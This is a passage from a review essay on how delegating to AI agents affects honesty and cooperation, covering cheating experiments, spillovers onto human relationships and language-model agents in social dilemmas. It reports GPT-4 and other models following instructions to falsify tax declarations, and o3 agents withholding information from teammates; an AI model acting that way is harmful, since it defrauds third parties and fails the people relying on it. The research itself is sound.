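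The team then ran a tax game, in which cheating had a victim. People earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it, and a 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Someone who had earned a dollar kept 65 cents by declaring all of it and the full dollar by declaring nothing. Asked to declare nothing, human agents did so in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 61%. The full breakdown by Köbis and colleagues makes the difference look less simple:

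| When asked to declare nothing | Declared everything | Declared part | Declared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human agents** | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| **GPT-4** | 35% | 4% | 61% |

In this game, GPT-4 declared the full income as often as the human agents did. Humans who did not refuse outright often cheated a little less than they had been told to, while GPT-4 nearly always either refused or complied completely, and this greater compliance cost the Red Cross money.

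Köbis and colleagues also tested whether warnings would stop the models from cheating. They tried a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a reminder that false reports are dishonest, and a flat prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each warning either in the background instructions that a company gives a model or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly behaved honestly after any of these warnings. The other three models continued to cheat in most cases unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's message.

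All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current agents may comply at different rates. Vaid's 2026 experiments suggest that models now differ widely in how readily they cheat, although nobody had asked those agents to cheat. The results on rules, training data and goals are less likely to be out of date, because the machines in those experiments were simple programs and the dishonesty came from the people instructing them.

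### Free-riding and lying are different temptations

Vague instructions partly explain why some results are hopeful and others worrying. People who programmed a car or an agent in the shared-risk game mostly chose its actions directly, so they could not free-ride without choosing to. Honesty fell most when people could leave the method to the machine, though it also fell when they had to write exact rules.

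That drop may have to do with the kind of temptation each task creates. In the shared-risk game, many people want the group to succeed but become discouraged when others give too little. A plan made in advance protects them from that reaction. The die-roll task has no partner who could disappoint them, so committing in advance has no such benefit. It may even increase dishonesty, because a person reporting ten rolls has to lie each time and can have second thoughts, whereas someone who writes a dishonest rule for a machine only has to do so once.

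Delegation also had less room to improve honesty in the die-roll task, where 95% of people were already honest, than to improve cooperation in the shared-risk game, where a third of the human groups failed. Free-riders in that game risked their own money if the group missed the target, while people who lied about a die roll lost nothing.

Research on delegation between humans fits this account. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had to share money with a stranger chose the human agents who would give the least, apparently because this let them avoid blame. In another experiment they cite, delegation helped groups reach a shared target. They also cite studies in which people designed software to negotiate for them more selfishly than people usually do face to face. So honest delegation can also make people less generous, particularly where one side's gain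 is the other's loss.

### What should an agent refuse to do?

Vague goals would do less damage if agents refused dishonest instructions. Developers could go further and build agents that refuse to act selfishly at all. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) examines what could happen if people could choose between an agent that always cooperates and one that leaves the decision to its owner, and could see which kind a partner was using.

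In their model, some people are selfish and others are glad to cooperate if their partner does. Suppose these conditional cooperators get satisfaction worth an extra 2 from mutual giving in the donation game, which makes it worth 4 in all. They make up a share x of the population but cannot tell who else is like them. If they all give, each can expect 4x − (1 − x), while one who doesn't give can expect 3x. Giving is therefore worth the risk only if x is at least one half.

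An agent that visibly always gives changes this, because other conditional cooperators who see it know that they can safely give too. The first person to use such an agent can expect 4x − (1 − x), compared with 0 if everyone keeps. Using it is worthwhile when

4x − (1 − x) > 0, which simplifies to x > 1/5.

The agent thus makes some cooperation possible in populations where one fifth to one half of the people are conditional cooperators. But selfish people can also see the agent. They keep, earning 3 while the agent's owner loses 1. If people who earn more become more common over time, the share of conditional cooperators falls until nobody has a reason to use the agent. Ao and Wu found that owners could avoid this if they could turn away partners whose agents had no such limits. Everybody then used the cooperative agent in one stable outcome, but selfish people still earned more in other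 outcomes.

This theoretical result assumes that each agent either always cooperates or has no limits, but it suggests that developers should treat refusing to lie differently from refusing to defect. An agent that gives to everyone exposes its owner to exploitation, so it should be free to stop giving to a partner who does not reciprocate. Refusing to falsify a tax return, however, costs the owner only money that the owner had no right to keep.

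Owners may still prefer an agent that will cheat. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose between agents based on their past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A company whose agents refuse to cheat could therefore lose customers to one whose agents comply, unless a law or common standard applies to both.

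### Better instructions

Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people easily claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. When the only practical way to instruct an agent is to give it a goal, the interface could show the goal's consequences before the owner confirms it. In the die-roll task, for example, it could show that the rolls add up to 35 and that the agent will report 47. The owner could still go ahead, but would have to approve the lie itself. Since honesty also fell when people gave explicit rules, this would probably not bring honesty back to 95%.

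A company can also automatically add a specific prohibition to the end of every user's message. This is practical for a tax program, whose designers know which lies to expect, but much harder for a general assistant, because its designers would have to write a prohibition for every task.

People should also be able to do a task themselves. After trying both, 74% of participants in the die-roll and tax experiments said they would rather do the task themselves in future, and the preference was strongest among those who had been honest. Making delegation visible might help a little, since people in Dvorak's ChatGPT experiment delegated slightly more in secret. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an earlier version of that study, reports that they delegated 42% of decisions in secret and 38% when delegation was visible. Some people may have been using the AI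 to avoid blame, which would be harder if there were a record of who instructed an agent to do what.

For shared projects, designers could ask people to set out a plan before the work starts and let them revise it later, since de Melo's results suggest that people still cooperate when they can do this. Designers should also show each person how much others are contributing, or the most generous may end up covering everyone else's share.

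Few experiments address these choices. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which had people delegate decisions in a structured way. Two additions to the existing designs would be especially useful. In the die-roll task, some people could commit in advance, without a machine, to what they would report for each number. If their honesty also fell to about 75%, the cause would be deciding in advance, and if it stayed at 95%, the cause would be the machine. In the shared-risk game, some people could set a dial between "protect the group" and "maximize my earnings" instead of choosing contributions. If many of their groups then failed, vague instructions would threaten generosity as well as honesty.

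## Do the effects reach people who are not using AI?

When someone delegates a task to an AI, the people they deal with have not chosen to involve one. A spillover is a change in how people treat each other that comes from AI they are not using at that moment. Arguably, it matters little that people exploit machines, or lie more easily through them, as long as they go on treating each other as before. The damage would be much greater if they carried over to each other what they had learned from dealing with machines. In the donation game, refusing to give to a machine that has no use for money harms nobody, but refusing to give to another person deprives them of a benefit of 3.

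AI could affect people even when they are not using it. They may change what they expect of others who might be consulting it, receive messages it helped to write, or keep habits they formed while using it.

### When others may be consulting AI

In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested whether people cooperate less merely because others might be getting advice from AI. In April 2026, 241 volunteers from a pool at the University of Bonn played two online games once each, in groups of four.

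In the public goods game, each of the four players had 20 tokens. A token was worth 1 to its owner if kept, or 0.4 to each of the four players if put in the common pot. Each player earned 32 if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed.

In the weakest-link game, each of four players divided 20 hours between a private project, which paid 1 per hour, and a group project. The group project paid every player 1.6 for each hour contributed by whoever contributed least. If all four contributed 20 hours, each earned 32. If one contributed only 10, that player earned 26 and the others 16. As in the stag hunt, a selfish player has reason to hold back only if they doubt that the others will contribute fully.

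Atella-Suri and Kube told 81 participants that nobody in their group could use AI. They told another 80 that they could not use it themselves, but that some of the others might. The remaining 80 could use AI if they wished. The table compares the two sets of people who could not use it:

| | Public goods: nobody may use AI | Public goods: others may use AI | Weakest link: nobody may use AI | Weakest link: others may use AI |
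|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What participants put in** | 9.5 | 7.4 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| **What they expected others to put in** | 7.8 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| **The least they considered appropriate** | 7.3 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| **The least they thought others considered appropriate** | 8.6 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.0 |

Contributions were about 22% lower when others might be using AI, and effort in the weakest-link game was about 18% lower. (The paper reports these gaps as 29% and 21% because it divides by the lower number.) Participants also felt less close to group members who might use AI, with an average rating of 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 11, compared with 6.2 in groups without AI.

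The fall in effort in the weakest-link game surprised Atella-Suri and Kube. They had expected people to see AI advice as clever and self-interested, which would discourage contributions in the public goods game. But in the weakest-link game, clever advice should help everyone see that they earn most when they all work hard. One explanation they offer is that participants saw both games as tests of commitment to the group. Another is that nobody knew what the AI would recommend. This uncertainty was reasonable, because chatbots gave different advice when the researchers tested them. Asked about the public goods game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast advised contributing everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT mostly recommended no effort and Gemini nearly always recommended the maximum.

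The beliefs in the table help explain the drop in the weakest-link game but not in the public goods game. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a social norm as what people expect others to do combined with what they think others believe one ought to do. In the weakest-link game, participants expected about two hours less from others and put in about two hours less themselves. Among participants with the same beliefs, contributions differed little between the two conditions. In the public goods game, participants expected only half a token less from others but gave two tokens less. They also thought that others set a lower standard, but the gap in contributions was just as large among people with the same beliefs, and hardly smaller after also accounting for closeness. Either something else lowered contributions, or the questions did not capture what did. Participants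 stated their beliefs after making their decisions, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify those decisions.

### Why conditional cooperators stayed the same

Participants also said how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. Atella-Suri and Kube classed people as conditional cooperators if their contributions reliably rose with those of the others. Conditional cooperators made up 73% of participants when nobody could use AI and 80% when others might be using it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Free-riders, who never contributed anything, made up 12% and 13% respectively.

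This stability makes sense because people are told what the others have contributed before they answer the question, so doubts about AI cannot lower their expectations. Atella-Suri and Kube add that earlier research found people's cooperative types to be fairly stable across situations. People can also remain conditional cooperators while reciprocating less strongly. For each extra token that others gave on average, conditional cooperators gave about 0.94 more when nobody could use AI, but only about 0.80 more when others might use it. Most people were still willing to reciprocate, though a little less fully. If that is right, groups could recover much of the lost cooperation by letting members see what others contribute.

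The main result needs replication. The researchers used a one-sided test for their prediction about contributions, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Under a conventional two-sided test using the reported averages and spreads, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifteen for contributions and one in twenty for effort.

Participants may also have resented doing without a tool that others might have. Those who could use AI contributed similarly little (7.1 tokens and 10.8 hours), so resentment is less likely to be the whole explanation. But some of them may have contributed little because a chatbot advised it. A better check would be to tell some participants that others may consult a friend or a textbook. If contributions fell just as much, the cause would be unequal access to advice rather than AI.

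Earlier experiments also give reason for caution. In Dvorak's experiment, players who did not know whether ChatGPT had made their partner's decision treated the partner as they would a human. *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) found that giving AI help to only some players did not significantly change overall cooperation, although players without help saw assisted partners as more competitive and less warm. Possible AI use therefore seems to lower people's opinions of each other more consistently than it lowers cooperation.

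### Messages that AI helped to write

People often cannot tell whether AI helped to write a message, but that help may still affect how they see the sender. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) studied smart replies, the short suggested answers that many messaging apps offer. In the first experiment, 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue by text for about seven minutes. The software randomly decided, separately for each person, whether to show suggestions from Google's system. Neither person knew whether their partner had them. Any difference in how people rated partners with and without suggestions must have been caused by the suggestions.

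About 14% of the messages were smart replies. When someone used more smart replies, their partner found them more cooperative and felt closer to them. The partner's messages were also more positive, even when the researchers counted only the words the partner had composed. One person's use of AI can therefore make another person friendlier.

In contrast, the more people suspected their partner of using smart replies, the less cooperative and more domineering they rated that partner, regardless of actual use. Suspected and actual use were only weakly correlated (0.22). This evidence doesn't establish that suspicion lowers ratings, because people who found a partner cold may have concluded that the replies were automatic. If it does, people who write every word themselves will also get lower ratings when they are wrongly suspected.

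*Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and relationships, suggests that suspicion might matter because people who think AI helped with an emotionally important message tend to see it as less sincere and trust the sender less. This is apparently because the sender made less effort. Much of this evidence comes from asking people to imagine a situation. In one experiment the review describes, however, people whose conversation went badly put some of the blame on the AI instead of on their partner.

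A second experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues makes it less certain that friendliness spreads. They gave 291 pairs Google's smart replies, positive smart replies, negative smart replies or none. Conversations with negative suggestions had a more negative tone than those with positive ones, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted only the messages people wrote themselves. Conversations with Google's replies were also not significantly more positive than those without suggestions.

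Language models can write whole messages and adapt them to the recipient, so their effects may be larger. In the group-chat experiment in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025), an assistant that looked for common ground led people with different opinions to mix more. Even the messages these people wrote themselves had a more positive tone than messages in groups without AI. Everyone in the groups with the assistant had access to it, so people may have been copying its suggestions or responding to friendlier neighbours.

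In the same experiment, people who relied more on the AI's suggestions sent more messages, probably because sending a suggestion took a single click. If only some members of a group have an assistant, the others could find it harder to be heard, even if every message is polite.

Better conversation can also affect what people do afterwards. In the *Relational AI* experiment, suggestions that took account of the partner's views led people who disagreed to cooperate more in a game after the chat. According to Shirado, these suggestions changed how people said things rather than what they said.

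But polishing messages does not always help. In a Princeton student thesis, Dempsey (2026) had participants send each other messages before playing trust and coordination games. When a language model edited the messages for tone and clarity, players earned less in the trust games, especially in prisoner's dilemmas with a strong temptation to defect. This may be because people normally use careful wording to judge whether a promise is sincere, and editing makes every promise sound equally sincere. A single thesis is weak evidence, but it gives some reason not to judge AI assistance by how pleasant the conversation becomes.

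### Robots in teams and flattering chatbots

People also adjust to machines that openly take part in a group. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments by Traeger and colleagues (2020) in which expressive robots improved conversation among the people on their team. The robots admitted their mistakes, which may have made their human teammates more comfortable talking to each other.

Replacing a person with a capable machine can also make a team perform worse. In *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), teams played a video game, and the experimenters replaced one human player in some teams with an automated one. Those teams' performance fell even though the AI was better at the game than people were, so an employer who had tested only the machine would have expected them to improve. Atella-Suri and Kube report that coordination failures also became more common and that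 trust and effort declined.

AI can affect people who never work or talk with it. If someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, the answer can affect the friend too. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. The friend may then be less likely to receive an apology. However, willingness is only an intention, and some of these people may have apologised once they met the friend again.

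### Fair to agents, selfish to people

Accommodating agents could also lead people to demand too much from each other. Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, explored this possibility in an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game. One player offers the other a share of a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Each simulated person uses the same offer and the same minimum demand with everybody, and people tend to copy those who earn more. Without agents, offers and demands fall to zero.

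The agents try to make people fairer. They are more likely to accept generous offers, and they offer each person exactly the minimum that person demands, so people who demand more earn more from them. People do not know which of their partners are agents.

Suppose one encounter in ten is with an agent. Suppose also that agents accept an offer of 20% about one time in twenty, and an offer of 30% about nineteen times in twenty. The model's equations then give three stable outcomes:

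| | What people offer | What people demand |
|---|---|---|
| **The agents succeed** | 26% | 26% |
| **The agents fail** | 0% | 0% |
| **Unintended outcome** | 31% | 50% |

In the unintended outcome, agents nearly always accept the 31% that people offer and give them the 50% they demand. But people reject each other's offers, so the only deals are between a person and an agent. Nine out of ten encounters leave both sides with nothing, so people earn about an eighth of what they would have if the agents had failed. Cimpeanu and Stewart describe this as fairness towards agents and selfishness towards other people, although nobody in the model deliberately treats the two differently.

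This outcome occurs only if agents reward people for demanding more and accept offers well below half. In the example, agents accept an offer of 25% half the time. When Cimpeanu and Stewart raised that offer from 25% to 50%, the unintended outcome disappeared, because people who wanted a deal with an agent had to make offers that other people would accept too. The outcome also depends on what people offer and demand at the start, so the same agents can lead different populations to different outcomes.

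The derivation also assumes that people change their behaviour in small steps. Someone who lowers their demand from 50% to 49% still rejects the 31% that other people offer, and earns slightly less from agents. If they lowered it to 31% at once, they could accept everybody's offers and would earn more than three times as much. Real people can make such jumps, and they can talk about why their deals keep failing. The model therefore shows a risk to look for, particularly where agents agree to whatever people demand, but does not estimate how likely it is.

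### How long do the effects last?

Experiments that randomly assigned AI assistance provide causal evidence that AI-assisted messages change how people see and treat each other. These experiments covered conversations of about seven minutes, group discussions of about twelve minutes, and a game played right after a chat. There is also causal evidence that people cooperate less when others might be using AI, but it comes mainly from one experiment, designed to take 20 minutes, in which people played each game once.

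The evidence on habits is weaker. Drivers in Shirado's experiment hardly returned to giving way in the five rounds after their automatic steering ended, but the test was small. People also do not seem to copy good behavior easily, since those in Jiang's trust game did not become more generous when they competed with generous bots.

These effects could change with longer experience. People who worry about others' use of AI might stop worrying once they see that their colleagues still do their share, as the answers of the conditional cooperators in Bonn suggest. But habits take time to form, so short experiments are likely to underestimate them.

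A field study could follow a large organisation for a year while it introduces an AI assistant. The organisation would choose at random which teams get the assistant and which members of those teams can use it. Researchers could compare members of those teams who can't use it with people in teams where nobody can. They could record how often people in both groups answer colleagues' requests for help, and ask them each month to play a donation game, without AI, with someone from another team. The study would need almost 200 people without access in each group to reliably detect a difference like the one in Bonn, and more if members of the same team behave alike.

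The timing of any change would help identify its cause. If beliefs about others are responsible, cooperation should fall as soon as people learn that colleagues have access to the assistant, even if few use it, and should recover when everyone can see who contributes what. If the messages are responsible, the effect should depend on how much colleagues use the assistant, whether or not anyone knows. A change in users' own habits should appear gradually and continue after they lose access. To test for this, some teams would have to give up the assistant after six months while the researchers kept measuring how their members treat each other.

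## Do language-model agents cooperate with each other?

When two people leave a decision to their AI agents, neither may see how the agents treat each other. Researchers study this behavior by having language models play social dilemmas against other models. They disagree on two questions, and the first is whether more capable models cooperate more. Some expect them to because they foresee the consequences of greed, while others expect them to cooperate less because they work out that free-riding benefits them.

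The second disagreement is about where cooperation comes from. If it is part of a model's disposition, owners should look for agents that tend to cooperate. If it depends on the rules the agents interact under, such as whether they will meet again, the people who run the platform may matter more than the people who trained the model.

### Overfishing and free-riding

The best-known early test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see each other's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to the lake's limit. If all five agents catch 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, so they can catch the same amount every month indefinitely. If they catch 14 tons each, 30 remain and grow to 60, and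 trying to catch 14 tons each again empties the lake.

The best model, GPT-4o, kept the lake or a similar resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of its runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did. Agents overused the resource more when they could not communicate. Piatti and colleagues attributed these failures mostly to poor foresight, and agents did significantly better when the instructions led them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When a greedy newcomer joined GPT-4o's groups, their survival rate fell to 33.3%.

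These results suggested that cooperation would improve with ability. The replication *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did better than general models of similar size. But Tewolde and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues and by Li and Shirado, in which reasoning models were more likely to free-ride.

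The two findings may be compatible. An agent that empties the lake will soon have nothing to catch, so foresight gives even a selfish agent a reason for restraint. In a public goods game, better reasoning makes it easier for an agent to see that it earns more by free-riding.

### Fixed kindness and reciprocity

An agent that cooperates may be giving to everyone or only to those who give back. Suppose an unconditional giver, a reciprocator playing tit-for-tat and a defector meet in ten rounds of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The table shows what the player in each row earns in total:

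| | Against a giver | Against a reciprocator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional giver** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Reciprocator** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Defector** | 30 | 3 | 0 |

An agent that always gives loses 1 in every round against a defector, while a reciprocator loses 1 only once and then stops giving. But two givers earn the same as two reciprocators, so an experimenter who only pairs a model with copies of itself cannot tell which kind it is.

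The difference matters for everyone else too. In a population of cooperators where a share g are unconditional givers and the rest are reciprocators, a lone defector earns 30g + 3(1 − g) on average, while the cooperators earn 20 from each other. Defecting pays when

3 + 27g > 20, or g > 17/27,

which is about 63%. Agents that are kind to everybody are therefore harmless in small numbers, but too many of them make exploitation profitable.

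Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found both reciprocators and defectors. Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. How the models responded to their partners is more informative:

| Model | Cooperated after partner cooperated | Cooperated after partner defected |
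|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first two behave much like reciprocators, and GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does. Llama 3.3 treats partners who defect against it slightly better than those who cooperate, so a partner could learn to exploit it.

Affonso's games also had a known end. In the ten-round donation game, a player who gives nine times to a reciprocator and keeps in the last round earns 21 instead of 20, because the partner has no chance to retaliate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, which Affonso takes as a sign that it may value cooperation for its own sake. Claude rarely cooperated after a defection, so many of its last-round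 refusals may have been retaliation.

Other models come closer to cooperating unconditionally. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners kept changing, as direct reciprocity would predict. Most of the models cooperated about as much or more with changing partners as with a fixed one, and a Qwen model cooperated in every round of both conditions.

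### Giving when it cannot help

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether agents stop giving when it makes no sense. They used the ten-round collective-risk game from the delegation experiments, but varied the probability p that players lose their savings if the group misses its target. Each player starts with 40 units, and a group that shares the burden equally keeps 20 each. A group that gives nothing keeps 40(1 − p) each on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only if

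20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 1/2.

At a risk of 10%, giving nothing leaves each player with 36 units on average. Human groups in the original experiment never reached the target at this risk, and reached it half the time when the risk was 90%.

Four of the five models gave about 20 units each at every risk level above zero. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually gave far more. When the risk was zero, contributing left the giver with less and helped nobody, but only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing. Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave 20.9 units on average, and Grok gave 37.4.

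The models may have done this because they thought the task required it, rather than out of excessive kindness. The original instructions stated that the group "must" reach the target but not what an individual player should want. Neutral wording made little difference. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's contributions at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 19.9 to 1.4.

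Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less when the risk was 10% (7.7 units) than when it was 90% (20.1 units). When asked separately, three of the models mostly identified which strategy earned more at each risk level, but this hardly affected how they played.

Agents that always give exactly their fair share also leave the group no margin for error. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, only 11 of 30 groups did, because Qwen usually gave its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. Groups of Claude Haiku agents, which tended to give slightly more than necessary, did better when one member was a Qwen agent.

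### Are abler agents more helpful?

In a social dilemma, an agent that refuses to help may just be serving its owner's interests. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) ruled out this explanation by letting agents send each other copies of information at no cost. Each of the ten agents held different pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete a task, and all were instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested every piece it needed and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

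Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents completed 79% as many, and groups of Claude Sonnet 4 agents 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% and the weaker o3-mini 50%, so a more capable model can do much worse. Across the eight models, all released by 2025, performance was almost uncorrelated with general ability (0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out even a strong relationship.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When software made all the requests and the agents only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 withheld information.

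The same conclusion about o3-mini rests on less clear evidence. The model answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version, yet its performance dropped from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. The automatic requests may have changed its behaviour, perhaps because there were many more of them. A small bonus for sharing improved the performance of models that withheld information, while step-by-step instructions helped those that had trouble with the task.

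Even with larger samples, it is unclear whether more capable models cooperate more. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while at Google it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones from the same company. However, most of the largest models played only against fixed strategies, while the smaller ones also played each other, so the difference in partners may explain part of the gap.

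In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 openly available models play the same six games. Larger models came closer to the best outcome for the group, and reasoning versions were no more selfish on average than the others. Greater ability may therefore help when agents fail because they misunderstand the game, but it does not ensure that they will use their understanding to benefit the group.

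Economists use the term "moral hazard" for situations where someone may avoid effort because others cannot see it or because others get most of the benefit. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had each agent choose between earning 0.35 on its own work and paying a fee to discover a hidden danger in its partner's task. In one version, with scripted partners, discovering the danger was worth 1 to the pair. With a fee of 0.10, helping cost the agent 0.45 in total, including the 0.35 it gave up. Helping therefore always benefited the pair, but the helper gained only if it received more than 45% of the benefit.

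OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation closely. It never helped when its share was five percentage points below the break-even level and always helped when its share was five points above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46%. All three models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so the difference was in how they acted on that information.

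But Fable 5's generosity did not carry over to the full version of the game, where it also had to pass on a warning and its partner was another model. In that version, it looked for the danger 56% of the time when the fee was zero and only 6% when the fee was 0.15. A disposition is hard to call stable if a small change in the task can have this effect.

### When agents remember too much

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that longer memories often make language-model agents cooperate less, even though reciprocators need to remember what their partners did. Copies of the same model played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and could see up to 80 of the most recent rounds, or none. They knew that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, far above the one-third chance that tit-for-tat needs in the donation game.

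Agents that could see no previous rounds mostly defected. Seeing two rounds greatly increased cooperation in most models. Histories longer than two rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperation by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above regardless of how much history the agents could see.

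The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long record of cooperation, the agents cooperated much more. A single defection can provoke retaliation, and a long history keeps both visible to the agents for many rounds. In many cases, agents also sustained cooperation better when they did not reason before choosing, perhaps because reasoning gave them more opportunity to dwell on past defections.

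Liu and colleagues then trained one small model on examples of reasoning about the future. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, even in games it had not trained on. But 98% of the examples also ended in cooperation, so the model may have simply learned to cooperate, and the result does not prove that looking ahead caused the increase.

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, traced the problem to how a raw language model is turned into an assistant. Developers first train the model on example answers, then adjust it using people's preferences or other rewards. The study compared seven small models at each stage. When agents could see 40 rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point on average in the raw models, 8 points after the first stage of training and 11 points after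 the second.

In the donation game, the raw models gave 53% to 54% of the time regardless of how large the benefit was, which is close to chance. The fully trained models gave about 10% of the time. Training may have replaced nearly random choices with deliberate ones that were more often selfish, rather than making cooperative models less cooperative.

### Changing the rules

If agents cooperate only when it benefits them, better rules should increase cooperation even among selfish agents. *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, tested this with six models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2. Each player gains by slightly undercutting the other,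 so selfish players end up with $2 each when they could both have had $5.

The instructions told every agent to maximise its own points. In a single round without special rules, the five newer models defected nearly every time, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four kinds of rule:

- **Repetition.** The same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw their last three rounds.
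- **Reputation.** Partners changed every round, but agents could see what their new partner had done before. In a fuller version, they could also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Agents proposed and voted on a mediator, a published rule that would choose for anyone who delegated to it.
- **Contracts.** Agents proposed and voted on contracts with side payments, and everyone then had to accept the winning one.

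A good mediator for the donation game would give on behalf of both players if both delegate, and keep on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and keeping earns 0. If the other player doesn't, the two choices earn the same, so a selfish player never earns less by delegating than by keeping.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved across all four games. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps:

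| Rule | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these rules except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in every game under the same strict standard of stability. In practice, contracts and mediation worked best, probably because they left less to the agents' judgement once someone had proposed a good rule. Under the reputation rules, agents treated partners with no record better than partners who had just cooperated, and extra information worsened the results. Repetition worked well only because the partner stayed the same.

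Without special rules, selection made the outcome worse because it drove out the more generous agents. With the rules, defectors earned less and disappeared, and so did models such as GPT-4o that often failed to delegate even when delegating was clearly in their interest. Repetition worked well here without a mediator or enforceable contract. When the agents explained their choices, they mostly mentioned their own payoff. Agents with no apparent concern for others can therefore cooperate almost perfectly under suitable rules.

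The simulation covers only the six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, so nobody could enter a new agent designed to exploit the others, as a company might in a real market. The contracts were also enforced automatically, as in the theory of commitment. The result also depends on how agents compete. In the collective-risk game, whoever gives least always earns more than the rest of the group. When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection within a single group of six, the lowest contributor won. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the models were chosen at random. In larger populations, where groups compete indirectly with each other, selection favoured the model that gave exactly its fair share.

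Some rules that help people cooperate can backfire with language-model agents. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents could pay to punish each other in a public goods game. Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment.

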